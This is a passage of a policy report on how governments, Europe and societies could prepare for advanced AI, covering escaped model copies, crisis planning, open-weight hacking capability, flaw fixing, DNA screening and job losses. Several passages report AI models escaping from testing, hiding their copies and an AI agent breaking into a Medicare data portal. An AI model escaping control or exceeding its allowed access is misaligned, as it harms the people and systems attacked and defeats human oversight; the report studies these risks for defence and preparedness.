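TIME suggested that the proposals could catch on in other countries with limited jurisdiction. But a British law of this kind would do little about a computer in Virginia. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* that the United States hosts roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and Europe about 5%. If escaped copies of a model were spread randomly in proportion to that capacity, an American order could reach about three in four of them and a European order about one in 20. The actual shares could differ, because a model trying to stay hidden would not choose its locations at random.

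Shutting down the machines the copies had infected would be harder than shutting down the copies themselves. RAND's players doubted that the American government could order a wide shutdown of robots, vehicles and industrial controls. They did not know which systems were most at risk, and many of the machines might come from foreign manufacturers. Some suggested building physical off switches into such products, since an attacker could disable a switch that relied on software. In two of the exercises, players worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights. Hackers could target a switch that officials can reach, and a future government could misuse it.

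### Whom would they call abroad?

American officials would need help from the Irish and Singaporean governments on Monday, because there are copies in both countries. The cyber teams probably have each other's phone numbers, but it is less clear who could authorise drastic action. According to Negele and colleagues, the EU's reliance on consensus slows its response to crises, and many of the relevant powers over defence, intelligence and infrastructure belong to its member states.

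China might be easier to approach about an AI crisis than its rivalry with the United States suggests. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas that need monitoring and prevention, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). This gives Chinese officials a reason to respond if another government contacts them about an AI incident, though it does not mean that anyone has practised a response.

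Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing a lead institution for each type of crisis before one occurs, and checking which contacts at AI companies, cloud providers and foreign regulators would answer. Both steps take little effort and don't require agreement about AI timelines, so there seems to be little reason to delay them.

Good contacts would help only if the copies were still few enough to find. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes events in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. He argues that for the second kind, governments must invest in resilience immediately to limit what an AI system could attack. In the imagined case, regaining control might go from extremely costly to impossible while officials worked out who was responsible.

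### Why Britain's risk assessment leaves out many AI dangers

Britain has one of the more developed systems for planning for disasters. Its National Security Risk Assessment ranks dangers by likelihood and impact, and the government publishes a version as the National Risk Register. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks that assessors expect less often than once in 100,000 years. The system also treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-running pressure that makes other problems worse, rather than as a possible cause of a sudden emergency.

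The likelihood threshold is less strict than it sounds, because a danger with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening over the next century would meet it. Some forecasts put the chance of an AI disaster far higher. Assessors face a greater difficulty in giving a figure at all, because they have no past cases to base it on.

The assessment looks only two years ahead. If the chance of advanced AI arriving is the same every year, a median wait of six years means a 79% chance that it arrives after those two years, and a median wait of 14 years means a 91% chance. Many measures also take longer than two years to put in place. Officials have to start a four-year measure two years before the assessment would consider the danger it is meant for.

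The limits exist because emergency planners use these documents to decide what to buy and practise, and a register of every conceivable disaster would be useless to them. But the limits no longer justify leaving out AI systems that escape from testing, because OpenAI's models did so in July.

Britain has started to work around the problem. In its Resilience Action Plan of July 2025, the UK Government promised to assess continuously how resilient the country is. It also added a National Capabilities Assessment, which looks at what the government can do in an emergency instead of ranking what might cause one. Hospitals need to be able to work without their computers whether a criminal, a foreign army or an AI agent has disabled them, so planners don't have to estimate the odds of each. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the 2026 assessment covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities,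 and for the first time a "red team" challenged the results by looking for weaknesses.

The assessment still lacks a set of AI emergencies to test those capabilities against. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the Government Office for Science in June 2026, describes five possible worlds, from a "Slow Burn" to a "Take-off", but focuses on the worlds themselves rather than what the government would have to do in each. Nobody has the job of turning such scenarios into a list of what all departments need. Mengesha and colleagues, who tested a method for doing this in a small pilot, called the capabilities assessment the only active British route to preparing for a sudden AI crisis. That suggests the emergency powers the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wanted were not yet in place by the summer of 2026.

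At least AI specialists are no longer the only people writing about the subject. In December 2026 the Institute for Government, better known for its work on the civil service and public finances, published *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*, which advised Andy Burnham's government on how to handle the risks of AI.

### How ready is Europe?

In a study published jointly by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, Negele and colleagues judge Europe by three tests and conclude that it is underprepared for advanced AI.

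The first is strategic awareness, the ability of governments and EU institutions to follow what frontier AI can do. Europe has few leading AI companies, so its officials often depend on outsiders for technical information. Negele and colleagues credit Britain's AI Security Institute with substantial expertise and say similar teams on the continent are still emerging. They describe the EU's AI Office as comparatively well staffed, but with a narrow mandate and a small budget. Germany, the largest economy in the EU, did not take part in key international AI safety forums.

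Their second test is competitive position and leverage. European models trail American and Chinese ones by six to 12 months, and the EU's start-ups attract only 6% of global AI venture funding. Europe's best source of leverage is the Dutch company ASML, which has a monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips, but using that monopoly as a threat would strain relations with allies.

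The last test is whether existing strategies are coherent and adequately funded. Negele and colleagues find that the strategies are spread across many parts of the European Commission and the member states, with little coordination.

The verdict is fair for a long transition to advanced AI, but less useful for judging an emergency response. A country with no AI industry could still handle an escaped model well if it had a good cyber team and quick access to American officials. Yet RAND's players found that even the United States had no plan. The study is also a review of about 300 publications, so it describes Europe's resources without testing how anyone would use them under pressure.

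Negele and colleagues recommend that the Commission's president order an "AGI Preparedness Report", ideally within six months, with the political weight of Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. The report would settle which responsibilities belong to the EU and which to its member states. Someone in Dublin would need to know this on the Monday morning of the imagined crisis.

### Could a crisis lead to agreement?

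International rules on frontier AI have made little progress, and Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, doubts that better summits will change this. In its study *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) explain that the United States sees no reason to constrain its own industry by treaty. China will not let outsiders inspect its companies' model weights and training. Other countries fear losing access to the technology if they press for strict rules.

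A crisis could change these calculations by making inaction more expensive than cooperation. The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in 1986 led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter requirements for banks. Wilkinson and colleagues find that reform after a crisis works best when it can use institutions, experts and monitoring that already exist. They therefore want governments to prepare several things in advance:

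- draft treaties that countries could adopt quickly, including "red lines" for unacceptable risks
- formal crisis roles for AI security institutes, which mostly test and advise today
- technical means of shutting down a model
- private channels between governments, like the hotlines of the Cold War

Such drafts are common in other fields. Chatham House notes that government offices already keep unused texts on subjects from arms control to trade, for when an event makes them politically possible.

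Frightened governments also pass bad laws. Wilkinson and colleagues concede that past crises "have not reliably produced good governance". The US Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, and the government later relied on it to collect the phone records of millions of people who were not suspected of anything. Having a text ready would not have prevented this, because parts of the law came from proposals officials had wanted for years. A draft treaty or emergency law is safer if people have debated it in public beforehand and it expires unless legislators renew it.

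RAND's exercise points to another weakness in the argument. Chernobyl was plainly a Soviet accident, but after a large AI attack governments might spend the first weeks blaming each other. If Washington suspected Beijing, the crisis would make a treaty less likely. Wilkinson and colleagues recognise the danger of blaming the wrong party and want experts ready to explain publicly what has happened, but those experts would need evidence that both sides trust.

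The incidents of 2026 have so far been too small to test the idea properly. The Medicare breach led Australia to plan tougher domestic rules, which is far less than a treaty. Even so, drafting texts and assigning roles takes few resources, and the work would be useful if governments reached an agreement without a disaster.

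## Can defences against misuse be built before dangerous capabilities spread?

A dangerous AI capability usually appears first in a few models whose developers can monitor use and block some requests. It then gets cheaper, and within months or years somebody releases a model with the same ability for anyone to download. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer". During the buffer, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

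The buffer ends because any given level of performance keeps getting cheaper, even as the best models get more expensive. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing power to train GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required.

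Toner argues against a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep such capabilities away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. At first inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that real nuclear controls were enforceable, at enormous cost, because bombs depend on a scarce physical material. The comparison is persuasive for hacking, which needs little more than a computer, but less so for biological weapons, which still require materials and a laboratory.

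### How long is the buffer?

The best available measure of how much time there is to build defences is how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, and its developer cannot monitor the copies or take them back.

The most detailed test of hacking ability is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave models 70 tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to some that require ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. No one was defending the simulated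 network, so neither model would necessarily get as far in a well-guarded company.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the group's findings, includes estimates for both hacking and general ability.

| Source | Date of estimate | Ability | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | about 3 months |
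| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

Half a year is a fair estimate of the gap for hacking capabilities. AISI found that the gap had narrowed, but Epoch AI's later figure is at the top of AISI's new range, so it is too early to call the narrowing a trend.

Models released a few months apart can still differ greatly in ability. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Two of those, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured when they appeared in April 2026. If open models take four to seven months to catch up, they would match those abilities between August and November 2026. A lag of six to ten months would push that to between October 2026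 and February 2027. AISI warns that the earlier lag may not hold for jumps this large, but defenders would be unwise to count on much more time.

Once an open model catches up with closed ones, using it costs little. At advertised prices, one run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

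Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open releases of a dangerous capability so that the buffer ends later, and testers can learn to predict the capability so that the buffer starts earlier. If testers gave a year's warning before the first release and open models followed six months after it, defenders would have 18 months. That is far too short for a measure that takes four years, but enough for one like SB 53, which California passed and brought into force in about a year.

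Holding back open releases is controversial, partly because defenders use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos's argument is stronger for hospitals, but Hugging Face's experience shows that a skilled company can benefit. In any case, the American government's voluntary framework for reviewing models reportedly does not cover open ones.

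In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. The Axios article *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations.

Toner does not promise that adaptation will work, and she is pessimistic about the world's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. She is also less confident about using adaptation against AI systems that escape human control, because people have long dealt with criminals who have better tools but have never faced machines more capable than humans.

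### Avoid, defend or remedy

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to decide what to do during the buffer. They trace harm through five steps: a developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Company safeguards mostly act on the first two steps. Adaptation is meant for cases where the capability spreads anyway, and it acts on the remaining three steps by helping people to avoid the dangerous use, defend against it or remedy the damage.

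Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to employees of an arms manufacturer, hoping one will give access to secret designs. The company can make the attempt harder by keeping staff names and contact details private, which is avoidance. As a defence, it can let only a few people open the designs, and only with a colleague's approval, so fooling one employee is not enough. As a remedy, it can store false designs among the real ones, so a thief who gets in cannot tell which ones work.

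Working through all three parts of the framework makes a planner consider what happens when a defence fails, which is easy to neglect. The framework does not show which measures are worth paying for, and Bernardi and colleagues make no claim about the merits of their examples. Some forms of avoidance also have limits. The threat of prison may deter a local criminal, but it does little against hackers who work for a foreign government, and nothing against an AI agent that nobody is directing.

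### Finding software flaws and fixing them

Software security is the best test of whether defenders can make use of the time before dangerous capabilities spread, because they can check their own code with the strongest models before attackers have anything as good.

They have found a lot of flaws. The standard public catalogue gives each one a CVE number. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another count found 97,664, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck says that AI is behind most of the increase. Some of it may come from changes in how flaws are recorded, because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, as the website Zero Day Clock explains. That alone seems unlikely to explain the rise within 2026, from 5,045 disclosures in January to 10,740 in August.

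VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and that this share has stayed steady. If that share holds, the number of exploited flaws still rises with the number recorded, from about 670 for 2025 to about 1,400 so far for 2026. Google counts far fewer, probably because its definition is narrower, but its figures also rose. According to Greig (2026), in *Google*, the company's researchers found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

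Large software companies have responded quickly. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, October 2026). This is good evidence that Microsoft can fix software quickly, but weaker evidence that its customers are safer. Wilson (2026) argues in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* that some bugs are much easier to exploit than others, so defenders can learn little about their risk from a count of fixes.

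Repairs take much longer in open-source software. Companies everywhere build this software into their products, and small groups of maintainers, many of them volunteers, look after it. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source groups access to its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and publishes the results. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November.

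| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Anthropic found | 37,966 |
| Possible flaws that outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
| Flaws that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave an earlier figure of 6% in June (97 of 1,596). If the two figures are comparable, the proportion fixed doubled in about five months. But the number of unfixed flaws rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500, because Anthropic reported new flaws much faster than maintainers fixed old ones.

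VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, counting only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, a detailed list on the same page as the totals above. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 entries since September but recorded only 15 more fixes. The ledger shows fewer fixes than the 629 in the summary, perhaps because Anthropic has published details for only about a fifth of the entries. By either count, maintainers had not fixed the great majority of the flaws.

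Some of the reports also waste skilled maintainers' time on flaws that turn out not to be real. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the possible flaws they checked, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers and warns that these may include false alarms. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

The ledger probably understates what the project has achieved. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Repairs seem to keep up fairly well when the organisation that finds a flaw also owns the code and employs the engineers, but work piles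 up when the flaw is sent to a volunteer. So paying maintainers, or sending them a tested repair with each report, would be a better use of the buffer than finding another 12,000 possible flaws.

A security fix protects people only once they install it, and publishing it can help attackers, who can study the change to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release attacked. Google's researchers attribute this year's rise in exploitation mainly to attackers quickly using flaws that companies had already disclosed and fixed.

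Deadlines for fixing flaws will also get tighter. EconoTimes reports that in January 2027 Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws. Researchers commonly use such deadlines to push software makers to act, and publish the details when time runs out. If a maintainer is overstretched, attackers could learn about a flaw before there is a fix.

If attackers use about one flaw in 70, organisations that cannot install every update can start with the flaws attackers are already exploiting on systems that outsiders can reach. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends using this kind of information, along with the likely damage to the business, instead of relying on severity scores. A bank with a security team can easily follow this advice, but a small hospital may not have anyone to do so.

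### Screening DNA orders and detecting outbreaks

The buffer for biological misuse may already be over. Toner judged that it had begun when OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats. Anthropic added extra protections to Claude Opus 4 out of a similar concern 19 months ago, and open models trail closed ones by only about four months in general ability. General ability is an imperfect guide to skill in biology, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other fields. But a health ministry should not assume that it still has time before such help is available without safeguards.

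The world also has more time because someone who gets advice from a model must still make the weapon. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous organism and whether that customer has a legitimate use for it. Bernardi and colleagues call this kind of defence avoidance. The checks work whichever model the customer consulted, so they remain useful after an open model is released.

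Many of the largest suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009, but a supplier that skips the checks saves money and may attract the customers most in need of checking. Governments have been slow to close this gap:

- In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order on AI led to a framework under which federally funded researchers would buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. His AI Action Plan that July again called for mandatory screening for federally funded institutions.
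- Britain published guidance in October 2024, but left suppliers free to ignore it.
- The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. If that law takes as long to enter into force as the AI Act did, it will do so in spring 2029.

The delay is hard to excuse, since suppliers already know how to screen and the American plan had support from both administrations.

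After someone has released a pathogen, disease surveillance can help health agencies notice the outbreak while it is small. Toner, who stresses that she is not a biosecurity expert, suggests other measures that might help, such as broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, stockpiles of protective equipment and the means to expand vaccine production quickly. All of these would also help in a natural epidemic, so their value does not depend on anyone misusing AI.

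Disease surveillance is weak in much of the world. The Global Health Security Index scores 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics, and the average in 2021 was 38.9 out of 100. In January 2026, the United States left the World Health Organization, which coordinates much of the outbreak reporting between countries.

AI helps defenders less against disease outbreaks than in software. A vaccine is the closest equivalent to a software update, but even in an emergency it takes months to develop, test, manufacture and distribute. AI may shorten development without doing much to speed up testing, manufacturing or distribution. Stockpiles, laboratories and trained staff therefore have to be in place before an outbreak.

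### How would a country know whether it is resilient?

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) finds that efforts to build resilience to AI are uneven and largely untested. A government may have a cyber strategy, a stockpile and a screening policy without knowing whether they are enough.

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to measure this. AI developers test what a model can do, but the harm it causes also depends on where people use it. Gandhi and colleagues would assess each country's vulnerability (background conditions that make harm more likely), coping capacity (what it can draw on immediately after a shock) and adaptive capacity (longer-term policies to reduce the danger). Assessors can't observe any of these directly, so they would use indicators such as the following.

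| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Dependence on digital services; number and severity of attacks | Population health; ordinary hospital capacity |
| Coping capacity | Incident response; number of security specialists; how widely organisations install updates | Emergency plans; trained medical staff; stockpiles |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; security standards for infrastructure | Screening of DNA orders; long-term planning for health emergencies |

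Gandhi and colleagues tried the method on Australia with public data, but did not try to calculate an overall score. They found it hard to judge whether Australia's resilience was adequate because they had no defined ideal or comparable scores from other countries to measure it against. Much of the data was out of date, and they found no cybersecurity index that published useful detail. They still identified several weaknesses, including gaps in medical stockpiles, DNA screening and government departments' compliance with basic security practices. About a year later, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare data portal. The break-in was in an area where Gandhi and colleagues had found a weakness, though better compliance might not have stopped it.

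The framework would probably be more useful to governments than to AI developers. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that a developer could strengthen a model's safeguards in countries with poor defences. This could work only for a closed model, because anyone can copy an open one across a border. The framework also leaves out loss of control, because researchers have not yet defined that danger clearly enough to choose indicators for it.

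Indicators can also make a country look better prepared than it is. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first in the world for preparedness. Covid arrived a few months later and killed more than a million Americans. The index was right to count the country's excellent laboratories and ample money, but its score was a poor guide to how well leaders would use them or whether the public would follow their advice. Regular exercises would give assessors some evidence of this, which they cannot get by counting specialists and stockpiles.

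## Are workers, welfare systems and public finances ready?

Job losses usually build up over months or years, which should give governments more time to respond than they have in an epidemic, when stockpiles must already exist. The best American payroll data show no general loss of jobs to AI so far, but they do show companies employing fewer young people in the kinds of office work that AI can do. Most welfare systems are poorly designed to help people who never get a first job.

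### What the 2026 studies found

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by "exposure", the extent to which a language model could help with or do the work. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall was 15% a year earlier.

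Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at the companies grew by about 6%. The gap among young workers comes from reduced hiring, as those in the most exposed jobs left or lost them less often than before. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

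The pattern in France is similar. *Generative AI*, a study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, compared permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 across occupations. Between November 2022 and March 2026, these hires fell by 28% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. The most exposed occupations now hire about 75,000 fewer young people a year into permanent jobs. But departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least. Companies that use AI intensively did not employ significantly more or fewer people than others.

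The Burning Glass Institute, an American labour market research group, looked at white-collar workers of all ages. Its *Rough time for office workers* (2026) reported in February that finance, information and professional services had been losing jobs since late 2022 while their output grew. In November the institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs*. They said the gap came from people never being hired and named AI as a possible cause.

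Statistics Canada is the most doubtful about AI's role. Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whatever an occupation's exposure to AI. They could not separate AI's effects from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States. The agency's newer study also found little evidence that AI was to blame for the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young Canadians has also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

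### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they count different things. The American payroll study counts people in jobs, while the French one counts hires and departures. Hiring can fall sharply without shrinking a workforce if people also stay longer, which is roughly what happened in France. Burning Glass compares the number of jobs with a trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. The other 800,000 jobs it counts as "missing" were never created, and their number depends on how long the growth of the 2010s would otherwise have continued.

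The dispute about cause is harder to resolve. Iscenko and Millet (2026) reject the view that the American data are an early sign of AI's effects, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that exposed and less exposed occupations diverged at times before ChatGPT. HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* describes research by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler that points to remote work instead. They examined 243 million hires in four English-speaking countries. Jobs that people can do from home overlap heavily with jobs that AI can do, and when Lambert and Schindler separated the two, the effect of AI largely disappeared. Remote work might reduce junior hiring because beginners are harder to train at a distance.

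Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, and adjusting for remote work narrowed the gap only to 15 points. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation narrowed it more, to 9 points. Adjusting for education, remote work and interest rates together left a gap of 8 points, with a margin of error that includes zero.

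That last result is hard to interpret because AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. If so, AI affects young workers through their education, and controlling for education removes the effect itself. The gap has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. AI probably caused some of the decline, but the 19% shortfall is a poor estimate of how much.

Governments can see who needs help without settling whether the cause is AI, remote work or a trade war. The typical victim is someone who cannot get hired. *The Weakest Link*, a study of young Canadians, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in their unemployment to weak hiring. The Bank of Canada finds that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations are increasingly struggling to find work.

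### Unemployment insurance and people without a work record

Unemployment insurance replaces part of the wage of someone who has lost a job. The normal rules in three of the countries with new evidence are:

| Country | Maximum duration | Work needed to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 weeks in most states, but as few as 12 in Florida | Enough wages over roughly a year, by each state's rules |
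| Canada | 14 to 45 weeks, depending on hours worked and regional unemployment | 420 to 700 hours in the past year |
| France | 18 months for most people under 55 | Six months in the past two years |

A graduate who has never had a job would usually get nothing from any of them. In recent years fewer than a third of unemployed Americans have received payments at any given time, partly because many had left a job voluntarily, used up their weeks of benefits or not applied.

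Some countries have a second layer of support that does not require a work record. Britain's Universal Credit depends on a household's income and savings. France's basic minimum income generally starts at 25, though younger people can get a smaller allowance while they follow an intensive job-search programme. Many of the people in the French hiring study are therefore too young for the minimum income and lack the work record needed for the first layer of support.

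### If change is slow

In the mildest future, companies adopt AI over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and reduce their staff mainly by not replacing people who leave. French employers seem to expect something similar. Genre and Parpais report that two-thirds of French companies with 20 or more employees used generative AI at the start of 2026, mostly in support functions, and that companies expected it to reduce employment moderately over three years.

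Existing systems would mostly cope. Unemployment offices already handle a lot of ordinary job turnover, and schools and colleges would have time to change what they teach. Tax revenue would probably also hold up, since most people would still be earning.

Young people would do worst. *The Weakest Link* finds that long spells of youth unemployment in Canada can now last almost a year, more than twice as long as in 2023. Even a young Canadian who qualified for the full 45 weeks of unemployment insurance could run out before finding work. Paid apprenticeships or subsidies for first jobs would address the problem more directly than longer insurance, and the case for them doesn't depend on a view about AI.

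### If a few occupations shrink quickly

If American companies halved their customer service staff over two years, about 1.4 million of the nearly 3 million representatives would lose their jobs, or roughly 58,000 a month. American employers already lay off around 1.7 million people in a normal month, so layoffs would rise by only about 3%. The unemployment insurance system could easily process the claims, and the effect on the national budget would be tiny.

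These workers would have a much harder time, because they could not simply find the same job at another company. They would need to learn a new occupation, and the record of retraining is mixed. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2018) combined more than 200 evaluations of programmes for the unemployed. The average effect was close to zero in the first year, but clearer gains appeared after two or three years, and they were larger for programmes that taught skills. In a large American experiment across 28 local areas, access to government-funded training did little to raise people's earnings over 30 months, although many in the comparison group found training elsewhere.

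Some programmes do much better. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, examined schemes that train people for particular industries in close contact with employers. Participants' earnings rose by 14% to 39% in the year after training. But the schemes were small and selected their applicants carefully, so a government should expect smaller gains if it trained a million people in a similar way.

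American unemployment benefits also end too early for a long course. They last 26 weeks, while the average gains from training take two or three years to show. A displaced worker in a state with shorter benefits would have to take the first job available. Longer income support for people in training would fix this, but only if the new occupation is still hiring when they finish. The failed forecast about radiologists is a reason to let people and local employers choose the courses, because a ministry may also misjudge which jobs are safe.

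### If AI takes over most office work

The most severe case is rapid automation of most office work within a few years. If 10 million Americans lost office jobs in one year, layoffs would rise by about half. Unemployment insurance systems handled a worse shock in spring 2020, when American states were paying regular benefits to more than 20 million people at once, though many waited weeks for their money and more than 20 states had to borrow from the federal government.

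Most of those workers were back in jobs within a year. Office workers whose tasks AI had taken over might not find work that quickly, and their benefits would be small as well as short. Florida pays at most $275 a week. Someone there who had earned $80,000 a year would get about 18% of their old pay, or $3,300 over 12 weeks. Retraining would be of limited use if most of the occupations these people could realistically enter were also shrinking.

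Governments would also collect less tax, because much of their revenue comes from taxing wages. In the 2025 fiscal year, individual income taxes supplied about half of American federal revenue and payroll taxes about a third, while taxes on company profits supplied roughly a tenth. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, income taxes and social security contributions bring in about half of tax revenue. These shares somewhat overstate the dependence on wages, because people also pay income tax on investment returns.

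The head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, warns that AI may raise growth while reducing labour income and eroding the tax base. A simple example shows how both can happen. Suppose a country earns 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners of capital, and that it taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%. Revenue is then

0.30 × 60 + 0.15 × 40 = 24

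If AI moves 20 from wages to profits without changing the total, revenue falls to

0.30 × 40 + 0.15 × 60 = 21

That is a loss of an eighth, and national income would have to grow by about 14% to bring revenue back to 24. Georgieva thinks AI could add half a percentage point to annual global growth over the next decade. At that rate, the recovery would take about 27 years. If AI added three points a year, it would take less than five years. Rapid automation would presumably bring faster growth than Georgieva's estimate, so the danger is greatest if wages fall well before output rises.

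The example also assumes the profits stay in the country. If a French company replaces its translators with an American AI service, France loses the tax on their wages, and much of the new profit may go to the United States. Countries without large AI companies therefore have more reason to worry about their tax base. They could tax consumption more, since people spend profits as well as wages, but a sales tax takes a larger share of income from the poor, who would need help most. Georgieva wants tax systems that neither favour automation too much nor impede it. That is sensible, but it leaves open who would pay for the benefits.

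### Can support wait until the job losses appear?

Governments have a reasonable case for waiting to act until unemployment rises sharply, since monthly employment statistics would show the rise. Studies still differ on whether AI has reduced youth employment at all, and *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), describes the net effect as uncertain because higher productivity could also increase demand for workers. Money spent now on people who turn out not to need it would not be available for those who do.

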